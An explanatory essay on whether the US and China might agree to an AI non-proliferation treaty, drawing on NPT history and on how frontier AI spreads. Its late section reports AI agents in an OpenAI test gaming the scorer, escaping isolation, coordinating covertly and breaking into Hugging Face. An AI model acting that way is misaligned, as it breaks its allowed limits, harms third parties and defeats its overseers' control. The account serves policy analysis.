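# Why States Might Agree to an AI Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the US-China Agreements That Could Come First

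## What an AI non-proliferation treaty would restrict

An AI non-proliferation treaty would aim to stop the most dangerous AI systems, or the means of making them, from spreading to countries and groups that do not have them. The model is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, under which five states kept their nuclear weapons and the other members promised not to acquire any. No AI counterpart exists, and as of early December 2026 neither the United States nor China has announced negotiations on one. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

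Proposals for such a treaty mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers make these models by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips in data centres. Engineers call the computing power this takes "compute" and count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Making a frontier model is slow and very expensive, but the result is a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, that is about as hard to copy as any other large file. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

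### Non-proliferation, mutual limits and confidence-building

Non-proliferation, in the strict sense, stops a dangerous capability from spreading to those who lack it but lets the states that have it keep it. Part of "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by the researcher Cullen O'Keefe, works this way. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), member states would jointly withhold the essential inputs of AI, especially chips, from non-members.

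Mutual limits are restrictions that the leading states accept on their own AI development, such as a cap or a pause. The fullest worked example comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects superintelligence (AI far beyond human experts at nearly everything) to end in catastrophe if it arrives soon. Its staff Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. That is a severe limit. By their figures the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much. (The draft also contains export controls on chips, so one treaty can hold both kinds of rule.)

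A confidence-building measure is a more modest, voluntary step, such as a hotline or a notification rule, that makes rivals easier to understand without limiting what they build. One example is the communication channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on in September 2026. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the channel is not arms control because it has no enforcement or verification and does not change the balance of AI power.

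The difference between the first two matters most, because they give the parties different reasons to sign and to cheat. Suppose Washington and Beijing agree only to keep some capability away from everyone else. Each loses customers and some influence abroad, but faces fewer governments and criminals able to use that capability. If one cheats by quietly supplying a friend, the other is less safe than it hoped, but it still has the capability. Now suppose the two also agree to stop their own development at some level. A cheater would then pull ahead of its main rival, which may learn of it too late to respond. Arms controllers call such a secret or sudden advance a breakout. Because each country fears one, it will want far more proof of the other's compliance before it signs.

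A pure non-proliferation treaty puts nearly the whole burden on the latecomers rather than the leaders, so someone has to pay or press the latecomers to join. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, notes that critics have long attacked the nuclear regime for dividing the world this way, and that an AI "club" of advanced states would draw the same criticism. Limits that also bind the leaders are easier to defend to everyone else.

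The treaty would treat China as a latecomer if it drew the line at a level only American laboratories had reached, and as an established AI power alongside the United States if both countries had already passed it. Hatz cites work by Boudreaux and colleagues on why this matters. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, because it looked like a way to make US dominance permanent. Beijing has the same worry. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026), says that Chinese strategists distrust agreements with a technologically superior counterpart, and the article traces this to the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century. Chinese readers could therefore easily see a text that American drafters think of as non-proliferation as a cap on China.

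### How AI spreads

**Chips.** Chips are the easiest input to frontier AI for a government to withhold. Scher and colleagues explain that they are expensive and specialised, that a frontier developer needs thousands of them, and that few companies can make them. The United States already restricts China's access to them. In November 2026, the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers could get under licence was the H200, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. By then the Commerce Department had also restricted the renting of better chips in overseas data centres, which had been the obvious way round the export rules. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI has delayed releases because it lost access to advanced chips, according to a Reuters report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

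Chips are also the only channel through which a government can partly take back what it has supplied. It can cut off access to a rented chip in an afternoon. It cannot repossess a chip it has sold to a foreign state, but it can refuse to sell the next generation as the buyer's stock ages. With the buyer's consent, inspectors can find the chips and monitor their use. This leverage won't last forever. DeepSeek is moving its software to chips made by Huawei, and Scher and colleagues warn that the supply chain will probably loosen the longer an agreement takes. Chip controls also restrict training models much more than running them. According to *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the best models from no more than a year earlier.

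**Model weights.** Weights can leave a laboratory by theft or by publication. Governments can demand better security against theft and prosecute the thieves, with mixed results. Far more weights leave by publication, which is legal. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes open-weight models as those whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and closed models as those people can reach only through an interface the developer controls. A government can forbid its own companies to publish weights, and Beijing may be moving in that direction. The news site Arab 48 (2026), summarising a *Foreign Affairs* analysis by the former US official Daniel Remler, reports that China announced draft export controls on AI models in the autumn of 2026. A ban has to come before publication, because afterwards thousands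 of copies sit on private machines in many countries and no authority can recall them.

Keeping a model's weights private may delay the spread of its capabilities by less than half a year. In April 2026, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic kept the weights private and gave access only to selected defenders. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had strong abilities of the same kind.

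**Distillation.** Securing a model's weights is not enough, partly because a rival can learn from the model without holding a copy. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers, which transfers some of the strong model's abilities. This requires only access, which AI companies sell to the public. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to distillation. AI companies are better placed than governments to stop it because they see the traffic. They can close suspicious accounts and hide the model's written reasoning, which is the most useful part to copy. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences in October 2026 and that DeepSeek is reportedly feeling the effect of such measures. A government can require these defences, make distillation an offence, or keep the strongest models off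 the market so that outsiders cannot question them. But it cannot remove abilities from a model that has already acquired them, least of all when that model's weights are public.

Better training methods let a developer get a more capable model out of the same chips, so a cap on compute alone would not freeze progress, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. For this reason, Scher and colleagues add a ban on certain kinds of research. Such a ban is hard to enforce because a training method can be shared in an email, whereas a data centre draws enough power to be noticed. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers. The nuclear record that Hatz reviews is discouraging. Before the war, the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade colleagues to keep fission research secret, with limited or ambiguous success, and Soviet spies later got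 through the Manhattan Project's security. Secrecy can slow the spread of a method, but no treaty can reverse it.

**Skilled people.** Researchers carry methods in their heads, including some that nobody has written down. Governments can tighten visas or bar their citizens from working for foreign laboratories, but exit bans are hard for democracies to defend, and tighter visas may send home the people a government wants to keep. So far, salaries and computing power have done more than law to keep researchers where they are. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research finding that 87% of the Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much and have fewer chips to experiment with. But some of the researchers who do go home matter a great deal. Yang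 Zhilin, who runs Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, returned to China from the United States.

Apart from chips, nothing on this list can be recalled once it has spread. A treaty could therefore withhold only the abilities that open-weight models do not yet have, and it would have to do so before anyone published them. That leaves about as much time as the followers need to catch up with the leader.

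### Why the United States and China come first

The Economist reported in May 2026 that the United States and China together house 90% of the world's frontier computing power. The article gives neither a source for the figure nor each country's share, so the figure is best read as a rough indication that little of this computing power is elsewhere. Qian describes China as far behind in the volume of advanced chips, so the two shares are certainly unequal.

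The United States and China also control different parts of the AI supply. The United States controls the supply of chips, and its companies have the strongest models. Chinese companies publish the weights of most of their models, which is why American officials, according to The Economist, see China's AI industry as a particular source of risk. An American-led treaty without China would leave the largest source of strong open-weight models unrestricted. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody held the rest of the world to it, the next country would probably need a couple of years. A bilateral deal would therefore provide several times as much delay as a unilateral pause, though the delay would still be temporary.

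*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the frontier. It takes an open model's score on a broad index of capabilities and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

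Three months is at the low end of the estimates. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed models on cyber capabilities alone. Epoch AI found that Chinese models in general, open or closed, lagged by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 in the spring of 2026.

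Part of the spread comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on those with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Public questions can end up in training data, so the private figure is probably more accurate. A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in capability. In July 2026, British and American government testers tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on 41 tasks that required turning a known software flaw into a working attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, full control over what the target runs, while the best models achieved it in about 20 tasks.

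Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reaches a quite different conclusion, that the gap between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because two models can have similar test scores even if one reached that level months after the other. The time lag matters more for a treaty, and most estimates put it between three and eight months.

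All of these figures compare released models, but a laboratory has a model for some time before releasing it. It has to test the model and may decide to hold it back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. In such cases, a count that starts at public release starts too late. Raschka likewise notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Chinese laboratories may have unreleased models too, but they publish most of what they make and have fewer chips, so they are probably holding back less. If so, the real American lead is longer than the published one. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much longer, including anyone negotiating for Beijing. Negotiators would not find out from a pure non-proliferation treaty either, because a company that builds a much stronger model and keeps it for its own use has not spread anything.

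## How the United States and the Soviet Union came to back the nuclear treaty

In the 1950s both superpowers helped some of their allies move towards nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union gave China technical assistance, and the United States placed warheads within reach of NATO forces in Western Europe. Ireland was already calling for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, but the superpowers took longer to work out how widespread proliferation would affect them (Gibbons 2021). By 1968 they were jointly sponsoring the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

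### From the missile crisis to the signature

The United States and the Soviet Union failed in their first attempts at nuclear cooperation. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) examines two of them. In July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each country could fly over the other to check that it was not preparing for war. The Soviet Union rejected the idea within two weeks. The second attempt was a joint halt to nuclear testing, which began in late 1958 and held for nearly three years. Diplomats tried to turn it into a treaty but could not agree on how to verify compliance, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

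American policy towards allies changed in the same years. Eisenhower had thought further proliferation inevitable. From 1961, the Kennedy administration discouraged allies from getting the bomb, tried to persuade France to give up its own, and fitted electronic locks to American warheads in Europe. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2021), intelligence officials in the early 1960s expected 10 to 15 nuclear powers by the mid-1970s, and many of the candidates (West Germany, Italy, Japan, Turkey) were American allies.

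During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the superpowers nearly went to war while messages between their leaders took hours to arrive. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct teleprinter line, the hotline. In August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty still allowed underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes without on-site inspections. The two sides could not agree on inspections, and leaving out underground tests avoided the problem that had held up the earlier talks.

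China tested its first bomb in October 1964. According to Scheinman (2021), the test led the Johnson administration to turn from plans to share nuclear weapons with Europe towards a global treaty. Johnson set up a committee under Roswell Gilpatric to review the question, and it concluded that the United States could stop proliferation, but only with Soviet help.

The Soviet Union would not accept a treaty that left room for the Multilateral Force, a NATO nuclear force that Washington was promoting and that several allies would run jointly. The force was meant to give West Germany a share in nuclear defence without a bomb of its own, but Moscow saw it as a step towards a German bomb. Between 1964 and 1966 the two governments worked out a settlement, which McDonnell calls the critical but often overlooked agreement behind the NPT. The United States dropped the joint force, and its allies got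 a seat on a new consultative body, the Nuclear Planning Group, where they could discuss nuclear strategy without controlling any weapons. American warheads stayed in Europe under American control, and Moscow tolerated them. The first article of the treaty reflects this deal. It forbids nuclear states to transfer weapons, or control over them, to anyone, but does not forbid stationing them on an ally's soil.

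In August 1967 the two delegations in Geneva put forward identical drafts, with the article on inspections left blank. Much of the remaining work depended on people who had known each other for years. War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War* describes how the Soviet negotiator Roland Timerbaev and the American George Bunn agreed on the scope of inspections during a hike by Lake Geneva. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force in March 1970.

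### What each side wanted and what the others received

Both superpowers wanted to keep their influence over allies, and an ally with its own bomb needs its protector less. Washington saw this when France built a nuclear force and acted more independently within NATO, and Moscow had similar trouble with China. The superpowers also risked entanglement, because a small nuclear power can start a war that its protector then has to join. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, Washington had good reason to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in as few hands as possible. The treaty also preserved the superpowers' military advantage. A bomb lets a weak state hold off a strong one, so each new nuclear power would have reduced what they could do with their armies and fleets.

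The Soviet leadership worried more about a West German bomb than about any other country's. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, writing in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), cites a Soviet diplomat at the UN who said that the treaty was "directed against the FRG", meaning West Germany. The diplomat thought an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious tension, but a West German one could start a third world war.

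The states that gave up nuclear weapons received both written and unwritten benefits in return. Under the written terms, as Mattelaer (2026) describes them, the five nuclear states promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, and all other states kept the right to peaceful nuclear energy under international inspection. Neither term was worth much, because the superpowers have not disarmed and the United States was already sharing civilian technology before the treaty. Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues (2015), in *Forum, No. 8*, doubt that either superpower took these obligations very seriously.

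The unwritten benefits mattered more. American allies got a promise that the United States would defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. *Friendly Proliferation* (Chevreuil, 2026) describes this exchange of protection for nuclear abstention as central to American alliance policy for seven decades. States without a protector got a better chance that their neighbours would also go without the bomb. For a country like Sweden or Egypt, that may have been worth more than any reactor, but only if somebody was willing to stop neighbours who tried to get the bomb.

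### Coe and Vaynman's theory

The usual accounts of the treaty describe it either as a grand bargain, in which most states chose to forgo the bomb in return for other benefits, or as a cartel, in which the nuclear powers forced an unequal deal on the rest. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that both accounts are partly right, because the treaty relied on both a bargain and coercion, and neither would have worked alone. They use a game-theoretic model, which describes mathematically how each party's best choice depends on what the others do.

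The argument starts with a superpower that would like only its friends to have the bomb, a step Coe restates in a review roundtable (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019). If the United States lets its friends arm, the Soviet Union will let its own friends arm in reply. The military gains roughly cancel out, but each superpower loses influence over the allies that now have a bomb.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a newly armed ally adds 3 points to its own camp and takes 3 from the other, and that the superpower protecting it loses 1 point of influence over it. If only the United States arms an ally, it gains 2 points and the Soviet Union loses 3. If both do it, the military effects cancel and each loses 1. If neither does, both stay at zero. Each would most like to be the only one arming its allies. But a bomb takes years to build and the rival can usually see it coming, so neither can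 expect to be the only one for long. The realistic choice is between both arming their allies and neither doing so, and the second is better for both.

That gives each superpower a reason to restrain its own allies if the other does the same. Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the two governments reached the understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and put the burden on other countries. In Coe and Vaynman's view, the superpowers could have pushed a treaty through in the 1950s but didn't, because each still expected to gain from arming selected allies. They changed their minds only through dealing with allies that had become difficult after acquiring nuclear weapons.

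In this theory, two countries could police more than a hundred because they had to coerce only a few. Coercion meant imposing sanctions, threatening to withdraw protection and quarrelling with useful friends. The superpowers could do this to a few determined states, but never to every state technically able to build a bomb, so most had to comply voluntarily. According to Coe and Vaynman, most did prefer a world with few nuclear powers to one with many, but a government that holds back while its neighbour arms is worse off than before. It will hold back only if it expects somebody to stop the neighbour. Coercing the determined states therefore gives the rest a reason to comply, and their compliance keeps the number to be coerced small. If either the coercion or the compliance fails, the other probably will too.

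To test this, Coe and Vaynman built a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or broke its rules, and they report that the reactions fit the theory. Coe writes in the roundtable with Saunders that after the mid-1960s the United States opposed proliferation to every state, including some that were suspected of pursuing a weapon but never did. Nicholas Miller's *Stopping the Bomb*, the book under discussion there, supports part of this with separate research. It finds that nine allied or non-aligned states sought the bomb after 1964 and that Washington took steps against all nine efforts. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had not found. But the reactions show only that the superpowers acted in parallel, not why they did.

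### The rival explanation: parity and West Germany

Nuti instead sees non-proliferation as partly a by-product of détente. While the United States was beyond the reach of Soviet missiles, sharing nuclear weapons with allies strengthened NATO at little risk to American cities. As the Soviet Union caught up, the same policy became dangerous. The crises over Berlin and Cuba showed both governments how easily they could stumble into a war that neither would survive, so they set out to stabilise Europe, where the most dangerous open question was Germany. Nuti does not think that French trouble inside NATO or the quarrel between Moscow and Beijing was the main cause, because the Soviet worry was Germany all along, and worsening relations with China only made the Kremlin keener to settle things in Europe.

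(Parity here needs a loose reading. In 1968 the United States still had far more warheads than the Soviet Union. What had changed was that either could now devastate the other whatever the count.)

Miller argues instead that China's test persuaded Washington that one new nuclear power would lead others to arm, so it could no longer oppose some countries' nuclear programs and tolerate others. Coe has two good replies. Many of the changes in American policy date from 1961 to 1963, before the Chinese test. The United States also went on to stop most other candidates even after China, Israel and India had armed, which suggests that new nuclear powers did less to prompt others than Miller's explanation implies. China's test probably sped up a change that had already begun.

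The best evidence for deciding between Nuti's account and the collusion theory is how the superpowers behaved after West Germany signed the treaty. Soviet interest in non-proliferation spread to new problems, when it should have faded if Germany had been the whole reason for it. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, American officials went to Moscow early for help with stricter export rules. By one senior official's account, the Soviet rules were already at least as strict as the American ones in every area. The result was the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their controls, though the harder negotiations were among Western allies, with France as the main holdout. In August 1977 the Soviet Union discovered that South Africa was preparing a test site in the Kalahari Desert and told Washington, at the risk of exposing a spy. American and allied pressure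 stopped the test, but South Africa still built six bombs. War on the Rocks describes an unusual degree of trust between the American and Soviet governments over the affair, and other states had begun to complain of "superpower collusion".

The same record contains exceptions that the collusion theory explains poorly. Moscow did not criticise India's 1974 nuclear explosion, partly because India might be a useful counterweight to China. The United States set aside its objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme when it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Nuti concludes that both superpowers pursued non-proliferation only when nothing more urgent was at stake.

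Nuti's explanation better accounts for the timing of the treaty and for why Moscow made the end of the Multilateral Force a condition. It explains the breadth of the treaty less well, since a settlement about Germany did not need rules for more than a hundred other countries or a decade of joint work on export controls. Coe and Vaynman's account of that breadth is more convincing, provided the collusion is read as a strong tendency that either side would suspend for a sufficiently valuable friend. The two explanations are reasonably compatible, because exposure to Soviet missiles was part of what made a reckless ally so dangerous to Washington.

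### Did the earlier agreements cause the treaty?

There is not much evidence that each agreement after the Cuban missile crisis (the hotline, the test ban, then the non-proliferation treaty) built the trust for the next. The hotline helped with emergencies but did not affect which countries would get the bomb. There is a stronger case that the test ban helped. It made it harder for any country that signed, including West Germany, to develop a weapon, and it brought senior people together. In the last days of the talks, Khrushchev discussed the rules for peaceful nuclear explosions with the American envoy Averell Harriman at a US-Soviet athletics meeting. The ban also showed that the two countries could keep an agreement if each could check the other's compliance from a distance. But in Maddux and Macdonald's forum, the historian Elisabeth Roehrlich asks how the test ban fits into Coe and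 Vaynman's account, and nobody there answers.

A common cause explains the sequence at least as well. Fear of war after the Cuban missile crisis, and fear that many more countries would get nuclear weapons, were pushing both governments towards all three agreements. The agreements also did little to calm the rivalry. In *Eight Pillars of the Nuclear Non-proliferation Regime*, Siracusa (2012) writes that Washington and Moscow laid the foundations of the regime piecemeal "without actually solving or taming their own rivalry". The Vietnam War escalated while they negotiated the treaty.

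The settlement on NATO nuclear sharing was the bilateral deal that clearly caused the treaty, because it removed the Soviet Union's main objection. It was the hardest part of the treaty, and the United States and the Soviet Union, the two parties that mattered, negotiated it early. This suggests that rivals who want a wider treaty should find the issue that would stop the other side from signing, and resolve it. A hotline may be well worth having for its own sake, but it is weak evidence that a treaty will follow.

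McDonnell draws a related lesson from comparing the nuclear-sharing deal with Open Skies and the test moratorium. Cooperation between nuclear rivals lasts when neither thinks the other will gain more from it, when leaders take a long view, and when cheating is hard to hide. The finding is suggestive at best because it rests on only three cases, but it explains why the superpowers could agree to keep the bomb from others years before they agreed to the first limits on their own arsenals in 1972.

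### The nuclear regime in 2026

Those limits no longer apply. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019. New START, the last agreement limiting the American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026 with no successor. The scientists' disarmament movement Pugwash (2026) reports that all nuclear-armed states are modernising their weapons and some are building more.

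Cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons lasted longer. After the Soviet collapse, according to the Arms Control Association, Washington and Moscow together encouraged Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine to give up the warheads on their territory, and they later helped negotiate the 2015 limits on Iran's nuclear programme. China, which had once openly favoured proliferation, joined the NPT in 1992. But the United States abandoned the Iran deal in 2018, and according to Dalton, Hibbs and colleagues (2024), the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 undid much of the remaining cooperation. Russia now buys arms from Iran and North Korea, which it once helped restrain. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* adds that China has also begun blocking pressure on both countries.

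The NPT's members review the treaty about every five years. Their 2022 conference ended without agreement after Russia blocked the final text. Hanson (2026) thought the next conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, faced the most formidable challenges in the treaty's history.

Even so, there are nine nuclear powers today, fewer than American intelligence expected there to be by the mid-1970s. The treaty has so far lasted longer than the cooperation that produced it. Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that this can't last, because most states have less reason to abstain if great powers aren't willing to coerce the few states that seek weapons. If more states arm in the next decade, that will support the theory.

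### Where the precedent fits AI, and where it fails

To back the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union only had to see that if one gave its allies nuclear weapons, the other would do the same, and both would be worse off. They did not have to like or trust each other. Washington and Beijing could reason the same way about giving dangerous AI systems to their allies. They are also well placed to coerce other countries for now, because they hold most of the world's frontier computing power.

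The superpowers learned from experience, turning against selective proliferation after France and China had become difficult nuclear allies. This precedent is less encouraging for AI because no ally has yet used a frontier model to escape American or Chinese influence, so the main cause in Coe and Vaynman's account is still missing.

The two explanations of the treaty also imply different timing for an AI agreement. If Nuti is right, rivals cooperate once each can ruin the other and neither can escape that danger by building more. The United States and China have no such balance in AI. China trails by a margin that neither side can measure exactly, and neither government knows of a level beyond which a further lead would be useless, so an agreement would have to wait. If Coe and Vaynman are right, settled parity matters less, and the two countries could act as soon as they saw that spreading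 AI to friendly states would leave both worse off. But each would still have to believe that a freeze on sharing did not favour the other, which is hard while the balance is still shifting.

Private ownership is a further difficulty for an AI treaty. In the 1960s the American and Soviet governments owned their warheads, so when they promised not to transfer them, they were limiting their own conduct. Frontier models belong to companies such as Anthropic and Moonshot AI, so each government would first have to bind its own industry by law. It could hardly do that in secret, which is how the superpowers conducted much of their collusion.

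The commercial value of AI makes that law hard to pass. The nuclear regime had most trouble with friendly countries over reactors and enrichment plants, which, unlike warheads, had a commercial market. In one of several such disputes discussed by Gavin and colleagues, West Germany agreed in 1975 to sell Brazil a complete set of nuclear facilities, largely for economic reasons, and American pressure to stop the sale caused years of bad feeling. Nuclear exporters could at least sell a reactor and hold back the enrichment plant. An AI company often can't hold back the dangerous part in this way, because a model that can find flaws in a customer's software can also find them in anyone else's.

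AI differs most from nuclear technology in how it spreads. In the 1960s, a government that defied the limits on sharing nuclear technology could help one country at a time, over several years, and the superpowers could respond before the work was finished. A company that publishes a model's weights gives them to everyone at once and can't take them back. Coe and Vaynman's bargain can survive a few violators because most states comply and the great powers can concentrate on the rest. With open weights, a single release undoes everyone else's restraint for that model. An AI treaty modelled on the NPT would therefore have to control the publication of weights by companies in the two leading countries before it addressed the rest of the world.

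## Dangers that neither government can contain alone

Washington and Moscow backed the nuclear treaty once each believed that the spread of the bomb would hurt them both. Three dangers from AI could lead the United States and China to a similar belief, and each calls for a different agreement. Criminals and terrorists could use AI in attacks, which is a reason to stop dangerous models from spreading. AI systems could escape their developers' control, which is a reason for the leading states to limit their own development. And one government could mistake an accident for an attack by the other, which is a reason to set up a hotline.

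### Attacks by criminals and terrorists

A safety rule in one country does little good if attackers can use a model from the other. Chan calls this "safety arbitrage" in *AI risks from non-state actors*, an essay from a track-two dialogue (talks between experts who do not officially speak for their governments) that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. Chan proposes that the two countries agree on what help with cyberattacks, chemistry and biology their models must refuse to give, and that they share information about people who try to misuse them. Zheng Lefeng, replying to Chan in the same collection, wants this cooperation to grow into a multilateral non-proliferation regime aimed at non-state actors. Zheng thinks the two governments could agree on such a regime more easily than on military or economic questions, because neither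 would have to hold back its own AI development.

Shared rules on refusals work well only for models that a developer runs on its own servers. People who download an open-weight model can train the refusals out of it, so an agreement against misuse would also have to cover publishing weights. Not all the Chinese participants would accept that. Qi Haotian, also writing in response to Chan, opposes broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities because they could hold back poorer countries, and prefers rules for particular high-risk uses.

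The best evidence of misuse comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which in November 2026 reported a clear rise since September in attacks that use "agentic" hacking frameworks, programs that let an AI model carry out a break-in step by step. Security teams use the same programs to test their defences. The NCSC had predicted in 2025 that most hacking groups would rely on commercial and open-source models. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, the attackers combine the frameworks with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. A ban on publishing weights would therefore restrict the open models but not the resold access.

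One of these frameworks, Artex, shows how quickly such a tool spreads. The FBI issued an alert about it on 13 November, and Albeu's *FBI raises alarm over global cyberattacks* reports that attackers had used it since at least August against banks, government agencies, energy companies and hospitals, and that some gained high-level access in under three hours. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the data of about 67,000 people. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex systems exposed on the internet. The developer withdrew the program on 8 October, but copies and modified versions still circulate.

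Japan's privacy regulator received 2,094 reports of data breaches between 1 April and 16 October 2026, compared with 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year. It received fewer than 200 a month until June, but 830 in the first 16 days of October. *Double Trouble*, published by Nippon.com, says AI is suspected of causing many of the breaches. It also notes that an attack on one cloud provider can affect many companies, so the number of separate attacks may have risen less than the number of reports.

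These figures come from the United States and its allies and don't measure how badly the same attacks have hurt China. That matters for a treaty because hackers can choose their victims, and a government may put up with criminals who attack only its rivals. Nobody can confine an epidemic to chosen victims. Chan considers biological weapons a particularly worrying form of misuse, since AI could help people without training obtain materials, make a pathogen and spread it. But the public evidence for this danger consists of warnings rather than attacks. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings adds that biological laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive sites that make traditional arms control easier. Biological weapons therefore give both countries a stronger reason to cooperate than cyberattacks do, even though nearly all the evidence comes from cyberattacks.

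### AI systems that escape their developers' control

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, though nobody had told them to. (An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a long task on its own.) OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a target program through a particular flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake because the flaw could not be used that way, and agents stuck on them started looking for ways to cheat.

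OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had set up a message board on a server meant for installing software, although OpenAI had intended to keep them apart. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and one agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Within hours they worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed the automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject flags obtained that way. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

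These counts are approximate. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and used AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. OpenAI's own technical report supports the main account of events. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents attacked Hugging Face because they guessed that it held material related to their test. They would have had the same reason to attack a Chinese company they thought held such material, so a loss of control in one country could harm the other without anyone intending it.

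Non-proliferation would not have prevented the break-in, because the model that carried out most of it was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and that had not spread to anyone. Preventing such incidents means restricting what developers do in their own laboratories. A company or country that accepts these restrictions alone may fall behind, which is the argument for mutual limits.

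The break-in is weaker evidence for a cap or a pause than it may seem. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it uses in its products, and it regained control by shutting the models down. Some of the failures were ordinary security lapses. On 27 June an alert led staff to an earlier version of the message board, and they decided to let the test continue. Strict rules on isolating and monitoring agents would address much of this and be far less burdensome than a cap, and each government could impose them without waiting for the other.

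Mutual limits become necessary if agents improve at escaping faster than developers improve at containing them. Some evidence suggests this could happen. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of the software server, took it offline and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by 9 July agents had reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

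### An accident mistaken for an attack

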